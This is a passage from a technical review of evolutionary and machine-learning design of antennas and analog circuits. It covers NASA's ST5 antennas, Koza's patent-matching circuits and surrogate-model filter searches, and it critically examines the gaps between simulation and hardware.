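The second algorithm did not allow branches. It stored each arm as the coordinates of its bends and endpoint, so an arm with four straight pieces needed 12 numbers. It kept the better half of a population of 50 in each generation and stopped after at most 100 generations, or about 2,500 antennas. The branching algorithm used a population of 200.

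### The fitness functions

The branching algorithm multiplied three factors and looked for the lowest result:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor measures the match to the cable. If v_t is the simulated VSWR at the transmit frequency, the program replaced it with

- 1.1, if v_t is below 1.1
- v_t, if it is between 1.1 and 1.15
- v_t + 2(v_t − 1.15), if it is above 1.15.

It treated the receive frequency the same way, with a threshold of 1.25 instead of 1.15, and multiplied the two results. Both thresholds are stricter than the specification. The penalty rises three times as fast above them, and an antenna gets no extra credit for lowering its VSWR below 1.1.

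For the other two factors, the program read the gain g every 5 degrees from 40 to 90 degrees and all the way around, which makes 792 directions. The gain factor adds up the shortfalls below 0.5 dBic:

gain = 1 + 0.1 × (sum of 0.5 − g over all directions where g is below 0.5)

The outlier factor counts the directions that miss the actual requirement, with a small tolerance:

outlier = 1 + 0.1 × (number of directions where g is below 0.01)

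Suppose an antenna has a VSWR of 1.2 when transmitting and 1.3 when receiving, and that its gain, considered at one frequency only, is −0.5 dBic in ten directions and above 0.5 dBic in the rest. The VSWR factor is 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82, and the other two factors are both 2, so F is 7.28. Raising the gain in the ten weak directions to 0.1 dBic would reduce F to 2.55, while a perfect match with the gain unchanged would reduce it only to 4.84. The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21.

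These limits on credit also reduce the reward for simulator errors. In Pitzer's search, a false 53 dB beat every antenna whose gain was simulated accurately. Under the ST5 formula, a false 53 dB in one direction counts the same as a genuine 0.5 dB. A simulator error could still help a design by raising the computed gain in weak directions to 0.5 dB, but any error beyond that would add no benefit.

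The non-branching algorithm used a simpler score. At each of the two frequencies, it added up the squared shortfalls for every direction from 40 to 80 degrees with a gain below 3 dBic. A direction with 2 dBic added 1 to the score, and one with −1 dBic added 16. Meeting the 3 dBic target would require 59 percent of the radiated power to go into that range of angles, which was ambitious but possible. The score left out VSWR, although Linden had earlier warned about such omissions.

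### Precautions against errors

The team scored every antenna with NEC-4 and expected small errors in both simulation and construction. They set the branching algorithm's target at 0.5 dBic to leave headroom above the required 0 dBic. The algorithm also made small random changes to each antenna's joint angles and wire radii, and scored the design by its worst result. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which makes sense because a change in shape usually shifts an antenna's best frequency.

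The largest known simplification was the ground plane. The satellite was 54.2 centimetres across, or 13 to 15 wavelengths, and simulating it for every candidate would have taken too long, so the searches used an infinite metal plane. Afterwards, the team simulated the resulting designs on a finite plane with the shape and size of the satellite's top. They could use this second simulation to reject a design, but not to guide the search.

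Linden's crooked-wire antenna shows why the check was necessary. Its metal sheet was about six wavelengths wide, and the sheet's edges added ripples of several decibels, far more than 0.5 dB. The top of the ST5 satellite was more than twice as wide in wavelengths, which should reduce the ripples, but Lohn and colleagues do not give the difference between the finite and infinite planes. An infinite perfect conductor also cancels all horizontal electric field along its surface, so no simulated antenna can produce circular polarization at exactly 90 degrees, yet the branching algorithm scored that angle. This error affects every candidate, so it probably changed the ranking less than an error specific to certain shapes would have.

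These precautions did not test how well NEC-4 models the wires. The example wire in the 2003 paper is as thick as the one in the earlier example on segment lengths, and under those NEC-2 limits a 4-millimetre feed wire of that thickness cannot be divided into valid segments. Four arms also meet at the feed wire's upper end, and errors near the feed affect both the impedance and the gain. Lohn and colleagues do not mention an average gain test or a second solver, and measurement provided the independent check on this part of the model.

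### ST5-3-10 in the test chamber

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. ST5-3-10 had branching arms, and ST5-4W-03 had plain bent ones. Engineers measured ST5-3-10 in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its gain met the requirement at both frequencies but fell steeply within 20 degrees of the vertical axis, where the original specification set no gain requirement.

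The measured VSWR was slightly above the specification. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once properly matched. The explanation is plausible because the specification allows less than 1 percent of the power to reflect, so an imperfect connection could cause the excess. The excess would also have had little effect, since even a VSWR of 1.4 reflects only 2.8 percent of the power, a loss of about 0.1 dB. Still, Lohn and colleagues call the antenna "100% compliant" partly on the basis of a prediction. They also count the lack of a matching network as an advantage over the helix, while acknowledging that the flight version might use a simple piece of transmission line for matching.

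The gain measurement is good evidence against simulator exploitation. If ST5-3-10 had scored well only because the simulator greatly overstated its gain, its measured gain would have fallen below 0 dBic somewhere in the ring. A smaller error could have gone unnoticed if the true gain stayed above 0 dBic. Lohn and colleagues do not give the difference between simulated and measured gain in decibels, so the test does not show how large the reality gap was.

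The 2003 paper gives no performance data for ST5-4W-03, but Lohn, Hornby and Linden write in a 2004 award entry that the two antennas performed very similarly. Branching therefore seems to have made the antenna harder to build with little benefit.

### A new orbit and a single wire

ST5-3-10 was already being tested for flight when the mission changed. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that a different launch vehicle would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees, about a third of what an antenna radiating equally in all directions would send there.

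The four-arm design could not meet this requirement because its symmetry prevents it from radiating straight up. Only horizontal currents radiate in that direction. Whatever the shape of the arms, the horizontal currents in opposite arms are equal and opposite, so their waves cancel.

The team therefore switched to a single arm. It also gave up branching because it had found branched antennas hard to build with the required precision. Lohn and colleagues had earlier described ST5-3-10 as slightly difficult to make without automated wire-forming and soldering machines. The fitness function had tested how well a design tolerated small errors, but not how hard it was to build.

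Linden and colleagues describe the revised fitness function. It kept the VSWR factor and gave each angle its own target gain and a lower limit. The penalty for each direction was

- zero, if the gain is at or above the target
- target − gain, if the gain is between the limit and the target
- (target − limit) + 3 × (limit − gain), if the gain is below the limit.

The program then multiplied each penalty by a weight and added up the results.

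| Angle | Target | Lower limit | Weight at receive frequency | Weight at transmit frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 35 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40 to 60 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 1 | 3 |
| 65 and 75 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 1 | 3.5 |
| 70 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 1 | 4 |
| 80 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 1 | 3 |
| 85 and 90 degrees | −3 dBic | −5 dBic | 0.05 | 0.2 |

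At the transmit frequency and 70 degrees, the penalty is 4 points for a gain of 1 dBic and 20 points for −1 dBic. At 35 degrees, the penalty for −1 dBic is only 2 points. Between 40 and 80 degrees, the target was now 2 dB above the requirement instead of 0.5 dB. Below 40 degrees it was 7 dB above, but the weights at those angles were small, so trade-offs in the search would reduce gain there first.

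A new smoothness factor replaced the outlier count. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so any unevenness in gain around the axis would make the signal rise and fall with each turn. The program calculated the standard deviation of the gain around the full circle at each angle from the axis, then added up these values with the same weights.

NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team changed the software, evolved a new design, and built and tested two new prototypes in less than a month. NASA approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7, after a chamber test at Goddard confirmed that it met the revised requirements. It went into orbit with the satellites on 22 March 2006. According to Linden and colleagues, it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. They do not report measurements of its signal from orbit, so the evidence for its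 performance comes from ground tests.

### How fair was the comparison with the helix?

The team also mounted antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two conventional helices had an efficiency of 38 percent, a helix paired with an evolved antenna had 80 percent, and two evolved antennas had 93 percent. If efficiency means the share of input power that a pair radiates, the two evolved antennas would radiate about 2.4 times as much power as the two helices, a difference of 3.9 dB.

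Linden and colleagues do not define efficiency or explain where the helices lost the other 62 percent. The figures also cannot be simple averages of two separate antennas, because the average of 38 and 93 is about 66, well below the 80 percent reported for the mixed pair. The antennas may have affected each other, or the way they shared the signal may have affected the result. The published patterns for a mixed pair are for a helix with ST5-104.33, which is not the evolved antenna that flew.

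The 93 percent arrangement apparently never flew. Linden and colleagues describe ST5-33-142-7 as one of the satellite's antennas, and according to W. Langdon's bibliography entry for *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011), NASA flew both evolved and traditional antennas. The relevant figure for the mission is therefore probably 80 percent.

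For the original orbit, the two groups designed for different gain patterns. The evolutionary team used the formal requirement of 0 dBic from 40 to 80 degrees. The contractor optimized the helix at 8.47 gigahertz for high gain at about 75 to 90 degrees, which the mission managers had said they wanted. The helix did not strictly meet the formal requirement, but the managers accepted it. In the 2004 award entry, Lohn and colleagues state that the contractor's antenna failed the mission requirements and the evolved one met them. This is correct for the written specification, but it leaves out that the managers were willing to relax the specification in exchange for gain elsewhere.

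The team also described the result more favorably over time. In the 2004 entry, they called the two four-arm antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix, but in 2011 Hornby and colleagues wrote that both "outperformed" it. The evolved antennas had the advantage of being redesigned for the later orbit's requirements, and Linden and colleagues do not mention a redesign of the helix.

The evolved antenna was probably cheaper to develop. Lohn and colleagues estimate three person-months to design and build the first prototype, compared with five for the helix. They do not say whether the three person-months include writing the software, some of which built on earlier projects. The evolved antenna also needed no phase-shifting circuit, which saved parts and assembly work.

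The project showed that an evolutionary algorithm could produce a satisfactory antenna, but not that evolution was the best way to find one. Lohn and colleagues wanted an antenna that met the requirements, so they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with other search methods, or repeat runs to collect statistics. A simple search that makes random changes to one antenna and keeps the improvements might have done as well. The branching and non-branching designs performed similarly, which suggests that satisfactory antennas were not especially rare.

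### Later evolved antennas

After ST5, members of the same team built and measured the TDRS-C antenna described earlier. The longest-running project since then is GENETIS, which evolves antennas for detecting neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter without effect. When a very energetic neutrino strikes an atom in ice, it produces a short radio pulse. The Askaryan Radio Array (ARA) is designed to detect these pulses with antennas lowered into narrow holes in the Antarctic ice.

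Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021), in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity*, evolved a bicone, an antenna made of two cones that open in opposite directions. The search varied the length, inner radius and opening angle of each cone. Its score was much more ambitious than the ST5 team's. One program calculated the gain at 60 frequencies, and a second simulated 300,000 neutrinos striking the ice and counted how many the array would detect. The best of 1,550 designs scored 5.2 cubic kilometre steradians, a measure of the volume of ice the array can effectively monitor. They report this as a 22 percent improvement over the existing ARA antenna.

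The score excluded power lost to a poor impedance match. With this loss included and a matching circuit tuned to 200 megahertz added, the best design's score fell from 5.25 to 4.00, below the existing antenna's 4.38. That comparison is unfair to the evolved antenna because 4.38 also excludes the loss. Four other evolved designs stayed above 4.38 with the loss included. But the 22 percent improvement does not establish a gain in real detections, because it compares two antennas that are perfectly matched only in the simulation.

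GENETIS also ran into a possible case of simulator exploitation. Early searches kept producing very short antennas, and the researchers suspected that their simulator, XFdtd, was inaccurate for them. They set a minimum length of 37.5 centimetres per cone, citing a rule that each cone must be longer than a quarter of a wavelength. At 100 megahertz, however, that rule requires 75 centimetres. The winning antenna's lower cone, at 45.4 centimetres, satisfies it only above about 165 megahertz. GENETIS also reports in a log entry that it simulated antennas at and below the minimum length and found nothing unusual. The short antennas may therefore have been good, in which case the minimum excluded valid designs.

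Rolla and colleagues planned to build a prototype of their best antenna. Weiler (2025) reported in *Building Status 06/02/2025* that the group was still preparing to build a prototype in June 2025, by then of a later design with curved sides. The evolved shape had no supports, screws or cable. When Weiler added them to the simulation, some versions gave gains near −300 dBi, which means practically no radiation. The metal in the cable connected the two halves of the antenna and short-circuited the feed. After 28 runs, Weiler obtained reasonable gains by leaving out the cable's conductors, although a real antenna cannot work without them.

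In a simulation with more neutrinos, both the evolved shape and the version for construction performed worse than the existing ARA antenna. Weiler does not identify the cause, but the optimizer's curse is a likely contributor. With 300,000 neutrinos, the score has a random error of about 0.2 cubic kilometre steradians. As of late March 2026, Weiler's report was the latest completed entry in the GENETIS log.

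The group also adapted its software for PUEO, a neutrino detector carried by a balloon. The 96 horn antennas that flew came from the Toyon Research Company, according to *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026).

Related work on general antenna design also remains in simulation. Rolla and colleagues assembled antennas from simple shapes in 2024 and modeled them as hollow and perfectly conducting. Foreback and colleagues evaluated almost 80,000 antennas in a two-week search on a supercomputer. They selected two with gains of about 3.8 dB in the desired directions, and suggest that one such antenna might replace a pair of ordinary ones in space. That would save money on a launch, but the gain still has to be confirmed by measuring a built antenna with its cable and supports.

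Other groups have built designs found by automated search. *3D Genetic Metamaterials for Scattering Maximization* (2024) describes copper structures that a genetic algorithm arranged to scatter radio waves strongly. They are not antennas in the usual sense, since no cable feeds them, but their design raises the same problem. The researchers etched the copper onto a board only 0.127 millimetres thick, to keep the board from disturbing the resonance, and measured the result in a chamber. The thin board reduced the reality gap by making the hardware more like an idealized model.

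*Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026) reports measurements of flat antennas with irregular outlines, some designed for 6 to 7 gigahertz. An automated search, though not clearly an evolutionary one, produced the shapes. Two of the built antennas reflected slightly more than the permitted 10% of incoming power. The paper attributes differences between simulation and measurement partly to manufacturing tolerances, because small changes in shape can noticeably alter an antenna's performance.

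## Judging claims that evolved circuits match human designs

Lohn, Hornby and Linden had built and tested both ST5 antennas when they entered them for an award in 2004. The award's rules required a result to be "human-competitive", a standard from Koza's work on genetic programming, but did not require hardware. Researchers have also applied this standard to circuits they had tested only in SPICE.

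### The eight criteria

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) defines an automatically produced result as human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria. The last column of the table indicates whether a circuit could meet a criterion without being built.

| | The result must | Is simulation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Match or improve on a patented invention, or be patentable today | Yes, since a US patent normally requires a description but no working model |
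| B | Equal or beat a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new | Yes, if the comparison can take place in simulation |
| C | Equal or beat an entry in an archive kept by an international expert panel | Yes, if the archive accepts simulated results |
| D | Merit publication as new science, even ignoring that a machine produced it | Yes |
| E | Equal or beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better | Yes, on the same condition as B |
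| F | Equal or beat something that counted as an achievement when it was new | Yes, on the same condition as B |
| G | Solve a problem of indisputable difficulty | Yes, if the judges accept a simulated solution |
| H | Hold its own in a regulated contest against people or their programs | Yes, if the contest itself is simulated |

The Humies, an annual competition since 2004, awards cash prizes by the same criteria. Entries must also have appeared in the open literature, according to SIGEVO's *Humies Awards*, but a paper based on simulation qualifies.

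The results on Koza's list of human-competitive results vary widely in difficulty. They include a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones, and a filter that matches a patent from 1917. For several circuits, including a thermometer and two amplifiers, the list gives only "numerous patents", so a reader cannot tell which invention each circuit is supposed to match.

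The criteria make more sense for Koza's question, which was whether computers could produce results that people would attribute to intelligence if a human had produced them. An engineer choosing a circuit for a product needs to know whether it will work, and the public version of the claim did not clearly separate the two questions. The subtitle of *Evolving Inventions*, a magazine article by Koza, Keane and Streeter (2003), described the results as "novel and useful enough to be patented". Patent law requires little usefulness, and many patented circuits never reach the market.

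An early tally, *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, included 15 results that infringed or duplicated the function of 20th-century patents, 6 that did the same for 21st-century patents, and 2 patentable new inventions. By 2010, Koza had counted at least 76 human-competitive results from many research groups and fields.

### A filter from 1917

One of the oldest entries is a lowpass filter evolved in 1996. The specification limited how much the output could vary at frequencies the filter should pass and how much signal could leak through at frequencies it should block. Both limits were equivalent to those of a fifth-order elliptic filter, a demanding standard design.

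The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor that diverted some of the high frequencies to ground. The final circuit had seven identical-looking stages, each with an inductor in the signal's path and a capacitor to ground. It met the specification in simulation, and it fell within the claims of the patent George Campbell received in 1917 for this ladder arrangement. Koza attributes his group's results on 20th-century patents mainly to a 64-node parallel computer that performed 0.44 × 10¹⁵ processor cycles per day.

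There is no known record of anyone building this evolved filter. That matters less than it would for an unfamiliar circuit, because engineers have built ladder filters for a century. Real inductors have resistance, so a physical copy would lose some signal, but the ladder design does not depend on an error in SPICE.

The same applies to an evolved filter that divides a signal between two loudspeakers. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* describes the circuit as having separate parts for the low- and high-frequency speakers, with no further connection between them. Otto Zobel of American Telephone and Telegraph patented this approach in 1925.

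### Six patents from 2000 and 2001

For a harder test, the group looked for recent inventions among patents issued since January 2000 (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003, *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis Of Post-2000 Patented Analog Electrical Circuits*). They worked on six circuits, using the function of each patented circuit as the specification. One had to provide a variable capacitance, and another had to test voltage sources at low voltage and high current.

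Each of the 11 complete runs produced a circuit that Koza and colleagues considered satisfactory in simulation. The count excludes partial runs made during debugging. A run took about 80 hours on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers, or roughly 10¹⁷ processor cycles. A single 1-gigahertz processor would take just over three years to run that many cycles.

Only one of the six evolved circuits infringed the original patent. The other five either used the same principle in a structure outside the patent's wording or solved the problem in a new way. According to Koza, this happens because a specification usually has many solutions, and a search is not biased toward the one a human found. He adds that the fitness measure does not generally cover everything the inventor considered, consciously or not.

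Testing under too few operating conditions also weakens the comparison with patented circuits. Suppose an inventor gave up some accuracy to make a circuit less sensitive to temperature. A search scored only on accuracy at room temperature could drop that compromise and produce a circuit that looks better because the test didn't vary the temperature.

There is also no known record of anyone building and measuring any of the six. Stoica and colleagues wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet fabricated a chip from an evolved topology, which suggests that none of the six existed as a chip by then, although someone could have wired one from separate parts. The lack of measurements is a real gap in the evidence for the five unfamiliar structures.

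### An amplifier with 16 requirements

The group's later amplifier has a specification much closer to a commercial product's, though it is not tied to a single patent. Koza and colleagues were working toward the LM124, a widely sold amplifier with a gain of 100 decibels. Their published runs aimed for 40 decibels, which is a thousandth of the voltage gain. They used five simulated test setups to measure 16 properties, including bandwidth, stability, supply current and the unwanted current flowing into the inputs. The researchers supplied a standard input stage called a differential pair, and evolution designed the rest.

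The first run produced its best circuit in generation 120. That circuit met every requirement except the one for supply current. It drew 30 milliamperes, or about 0.9 watts from supplies of plus and minus 15 volts. The penalty for excess current was too small to force an improvement. The researchers rescaled the penalty for a second run, whose best circuit missed a different target, with an input bias current of 112 nanoamperes instead of less than 80. Koza and colleagues do not report building either amplifier.

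The circuit diagram shows another problem that the score did not reflect. It contains five ideal current sources, ranging from 13.7 picoamperes to 1.37 milliamperes, a ratio of 100 million to one. On a chip, engineers normally make one reference current and copy it with current mirrors, whose output depends on the relative sizes of their transistors. No practical mirror covers that range. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) includes a diagram of the LM124 with four sources between 4 and 100 microamperes, a ratio of only 25 to one. The smallest source in the evolved amplifier may well do nothing, but an engineer would have to check that before deleting it.

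### Why industry did not adopt evolved topologies

In the mid-2000s, McConaghy and Gielen wrote that no company was using genetic programming to design circuit topologies. They called Koza's patent-quality circuits a remarkable success, and McConaghy had suggested the amplifier problem to Koza's group. But they argued that success in artificial intelligence research and usefulness to a chip company are different standards.

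Since the late 1980s, researchers had made similar promises about dozens of "analog synthesis" systems. Only a few had reached industry, and none of those chose the circuit's topology. Experienced designers therefore assumed that genetic programming was missing something too. McConaghy and Gielen agreed, although they thought it had avoided the worst faults of earlier systems, which broke easily or could not handle larger circuits.

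Designers start from topologies that have already worked on real chips partly because they trust them. Even when they create a new topology, they usually make a small change to an old one to keep some of that trust. An evolved circuit starts with no such record. McConaghy and Gielen wanted it to come with an explanation and formulas for its behavior, and ultimately with a working chip.

They considered the weak treatment of manufacturing variation the biggest technical shortcoming. Human designers build protection against it into the topology, for example with negative feedback, which subtracts part of the output from the input. Suppose a customer wants a gain of 10. One candidate is a plain amplifier with a gain of exactly 10. Another has a raw gain of 1,000 and feeds back a tenth of its output, so its overall gain is

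1,000 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.1) ≈ 9.90.

A search that simulates only the intended component values ranks the plain amplifier higher. If manufacturing lowers the raw gain of both amplifiers by 20 percent, the plain amplifier's gain falls to 8, while the second amplifier's is 800/81, or about 9.88. A fitness function that ignores component variation doesn't reward this stability, which is the reason to build the second amplifier.

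Layout is also easier to plan for a familiar circuit. Its designer has a good idea where stray capacitance will matter, and layout specialists know how to split large transistors into parallel pieces or surround sensitive parts with guard rings that keep out stray currents. An evolved netlist may have no obvious arrangement on a chip.

A failed chip can mean paying for the masks twice. McConaghy and Gielen consider the lost time in the market even more costly than the masks, so an unfamiliar circuit has to offer a large advantage to be worth the risk.

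### The 152-year estimate

To show what a more careful search would cost, McConaghy and Gielen assumed that genetic programming would examine 100 million designs. It would simulate each one at 8 corners, with 10 random manufacturing samples at every corner. Each simulation would take one minute on a 1-gigahertz computer, and 1,000 such computers would work in parallel. The time is

100,000,000 × 8 × 10 × 1 minute / 1,000 = 8,000,000 minutes,

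or about 15.2 years. Simulating the extracted layout would take about ten times as long, which brings the total to 152 years.

They considered some of these figures generous. Ten manufacturing samples are few, and a larger circuit could take 6 to 600 times longer to simulate. A difficult problem might also require 10 to 100 times as many designs. Combining the highest factors gives about 9 million years.

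The calculation is correct for a search that runs the full set of tests on every candidate, however bad. If each design instead gets one ordinary simulation and only the best 1 percent get the remaining 79, the average falls from 80 simulations per design to 1.79, and the search takes 124 days. Running the layout simulation only on a few finalists adds very little time. However, the first test might eliminate a robust design with slightly lower nominal performance, like the feedback amplifier above.

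A current processor core does several times the work of a 1-gigahertz machine from 2005, and a company can rent many thousands of cores. If these changes together make the search 100 times faster, it would take about a year and a half instead of 152 years, even without screening.

McConaghy and Gielen expected more accurate models to absorb much of that gain. They called analog design an "Anti-Mooreware" problem because each new generation of chips brings effects that designers have to simulate. Modelling one such effect, electrical noise that travels through the silicon, took 30 minutes on four processors, which they estimated was 120 times the effort. Falling supply voltages also make some standard topologies unusable, so the search becomes harder. Koza was more optimistic in 2010, predicting that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later. The two forecasts are compatible,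 because the old calculation gets faster but new chips may require a different one.

The assumption about the number of designs has changed most. MOJITO combined known blocks, so its 12-hour run on 30 processor cores used a tiny fraction of the estimated computing time, although it did not include layout. Systems based on language models often begin with known circuits too, so they don't have to search through 100 million mostly useless ones.

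### How much of the criticism Koza's group answered

Koza and colleagues had already acknowledged many of the omissions. In their 2004 slides, they listed corners, layout, parasitics and realistic sets of requirements as things their earlier work had not considered. They also admitted that withholding design knowledge from the search was irrelevant to a practicing engineer.

The 16 published requirements for the later amplifier work include tests with two different loads, but no variation in temperature, supply voltage or transistor properties. Koza and colleagues discuss those variations only as an obstacle, because they require extra simulations. McConaghy and Gielen suggest broader testing when they credit the work with adding corners for operating conditions and, very roughly, for manufacturing. They also credit it with using test setups from an industrial software vendor.

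The better reply is that a patent match is evidence about the search, and a search can be inventive even if nobody builds its result. This seems largely right for the 1917 filter. The fitness function specified what the filter should do at each frequency but did not require a ladder structure. The best circuit in the first generation was a single capacitor, and the search went on to reach the ladder that an engineer had patented. Building the filter on a chip would add little evidence that the search was inventive.

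The argument is weaker for a new structure, because a circuit that works only in SPICE is not a useful invention. Koza's most original circuits therefore most need hardware tests. The group also chose its patents by browsing for suitable inventions. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a success rate of 11 out of 11 on six selected problems does not predict the success rate on circuits that a company happens to need.

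### What systems from 2025 and 2026 have tested

Language models have made it much easier to generate a plausible topology. *AnalogSAGE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI agent selects an amplifier from a library of 50, another makes small changes to it, and a third chooses ranges for the component values. A numerical optimizer then searches those ranges with SPICE. The system also uses notes from its earlier attempts and about 10,000 papers on chip design.

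In one example, the first circuit was not stable enough. The system retrieved the advice to add Miller compensation, a standard technique that uses a capacitor to prevent oscillation, and put a resistor in series with the capacitor. The second version met all seven requirements in simulation. Analog engineers would recognize the change, which makes the result easier to trust than an unexplained evolved circuit, though also less inventive.

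The simulations used SKY130, an openly available set of models for a real 130-nanometre manufacturing process, which is a clear improvement over the idealized transistors in some similar systems. But Wang and colleagues report no corner simulations, Monte Carlo analysis, layout or fabricated chip. The example amplifier has a phase margin of 63.8 degrees against a requirement of 60. Saxena and Mandal's amplifiers lost 1 to 8 degrees after extraction, and a similar loss could put this one below its requirement.

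The headline comparison also needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved rose tenfold and success on a single attempt rose 48-fold.

| System | Tasks solved at least once | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SPICEPilot | 0% | 0% |
| AnalogCoder-Pro | 10% | 2% |
| Artisan-style system | 70% | 46% |
| AnalogSAGE | 100% | 96% |

Both large ratios are relative to AnalogCoder-Pro. Compared with the strongest alternative, the improvements are about 1.4-fold and 2.1-fold. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct that alternative, Artisan, because its code and circuit library were not public. The 96 percent success rate means 48 of 50 attempts, with five attempts on each of ten tasks. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

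Some of the systems described earlier go further. AnalogScout tests circuits at nine corners, and the agents built by Yoshioka and by Saxena and Mandal take their circuits as far as layout.

The clearest chip measurement of an evolved topology among the cases described here is still Stoica and colleagues' NAND/NOR gate from 2004, so a high success rate in these papers should be read as a success rate in simulation unless the paper gives measurements. Companies may have fabricated more recent evolved topologies without reporting them, since they have little reason to publish the details of a circuit they sell.

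### A checklist for reading a claim

- **Find the criterion.** Matching a 1917 patent, publishing a new result and beating an amplifier now on sale are very different achievements, though each can earn the same label.
- **Look for the patented or commercial circuit in the same tests.** A simulated circuit has an unfair advantage over figures from a data sheet, which allow for temperature and manufacturing.
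- Compare the fitness function with a full data sheet, and check for requirements the winner missed. The best evolved amplifier met all but one of its targets, but the exception was a supply current of 30 milliamperes.
- **Read the component list.** Picoampere current sources and overloaded transistors can be obvious in a diagram even when the output looks perfect.
- Ask what people supplied. The search may have started from a bare wire, a working input stage or a library of 50 amplifiers.
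- **Check the transistor models, corners and number of random samples.** "Real manufacturing models" may still mean one simulation at room temperature.
- **See whether the simulation included the extracted layout.** If it did not, compare the remaining margin with the losses that similar circuits suffer.
- For a built circuit, look for measured values, the number of copies and whether the builders used a chip or separate parts. A single working copy says little about yield.
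- Count the runs and problems, including failures, and recalculate any improvement against the strongest competitor.

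## Searching with a learned approximation of the simulator

A full-wave solver, which computes the complete electromagnetic field in a structure, can take minutes to simulate one radio-frequency circuit. Evolutionary and similar searches may need thousands of evaluations, and *Surrogate modeling of passive microwave circuits using recurrent neural networks* describes them as the hardest case for these solvers. Designers therefore often simulate a large set of layouts in advance, train a neural network to predict the solver's output, and use the network instead of the solver during the search. Such a fast learned approximation is called a surrogate model.

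The network adds an error of its own. If D is the amount by which it overrates a design relative to the solver, its score N is

N = S + D = B + E + D,

where B is the true performance, E the solver's error and S the solver's score. The difference between score and hardware, N − B, is therefore D + E. Running the solver once on the finished design reveals D, but E remains unknown until someone builds the device.

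### Alpha-RF

*ALPHA-RF* (Tran, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs band-pass filters, which transmit one band of frequencies and block the rest. Each filter is a channel inside a circuit board, bounded by two metal layers and two rows of copper-plated holes. More holes divide the channel into two to seven chambers, called resonators, with openings between them. Ten numbers specify a design: the number of resonators, their length and up to eight opening widths.

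The team simulated 100,000 layouts in a full-wave solver and trained a network to predict each layout's S-parameters from an image of its holes. S-parameters give the wave leaving each end of the filter as a fraction of the wave entering, and the network predicts them at 28 frequencies from 26.5 to 40 gigahertz. It takes less than 0.1 seconds per filter, while the solver takes an average of 4 minutes. At an average of 4 minutes each, the training simulations represent about 278 days of solver time, which is as long as the solver would need to score 10,000 candidates for each of ten filters. The network therefore saves time only if designers use it for many searches.

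On test layouts, the average error was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is full transmission. Tran and colleagues convert this to 0.1 dB for the strongest signals and up to 1.1 dB for signals at −20 dB. By the same formula, the error could reach 4 dB for signals at −30 dB. For blocked frequencies, the system accepts targets as low as −60 dB, where an error of 0.012 would be twelve times the signal.

The search uses reinforcement learning, not evolution. A second network proposes a design for a given specification, and the surrogate predicts its response. The design gets a score of up to 1 for meeting the specification, which guides further training. After training, the system generates 10,000 candidates in about 7 seconds and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The optimizer's curse applies to this last step because it selects the best of many estimates.

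Tran and colleagues checked the winners for six specifications in the full-wave solver:

| Filter | Target bandwidth | Bandwidth in network | Bandwidth in solver | Score in network | Score in solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.9% | 23.6% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 15% | 14.5% | 14.6% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
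| 6 | 20% | 20.1% | 22.6% | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Filters 1 and 6 miss their target bandwidths by 18 and 13 percent, more than the 10 percent Tran and colleagues allow for a satisfactory filter. Both had a target bandwidth of 20 percent, the widest the system accepts. The network predicted that both would be well within tolerance.

The average score is 0.93 in both columns, so the results show no general inflation of scores. Three filters scored higher in the solver, mainly because the network had underestimated how much signal they transmit. For filter 2, the network predicted a peak transmission of 62 percent of the incoming wave's amplitude, and the solver gave 80 percent. At least one of the network's outputs must have been wrong by 0.13 or more at some frequency to produce that difference, and 0.13 is about eleven times the average test error.

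Tran and colleagues also suggest that the network has learned the underlying physics, because it accurately predicted the behaviour of waveguides, which transmit the whole frequency range. This is weak evidence because the waveguides' openings were 2.7 millimetres wide, only slightly wider than the filters' openings, which ranged up to 2.6 millimetres, and because no search had selected the waveguides for their predicted scores.

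The paper reports no fabricated filter, so the solver error E is unknown for all six.

### A filter that was built

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, built a filter designed with a learned approximation of the simulator. They divided a small area of circuit board into a 13 × 13 grid in which each square is either metal or empty. They then simulated 100,000 random layouts and trained a network on the results. The network's average error on layouts held back from training was 3.2 percent. A genetic algorithm used the network to search for a lowpass filter.

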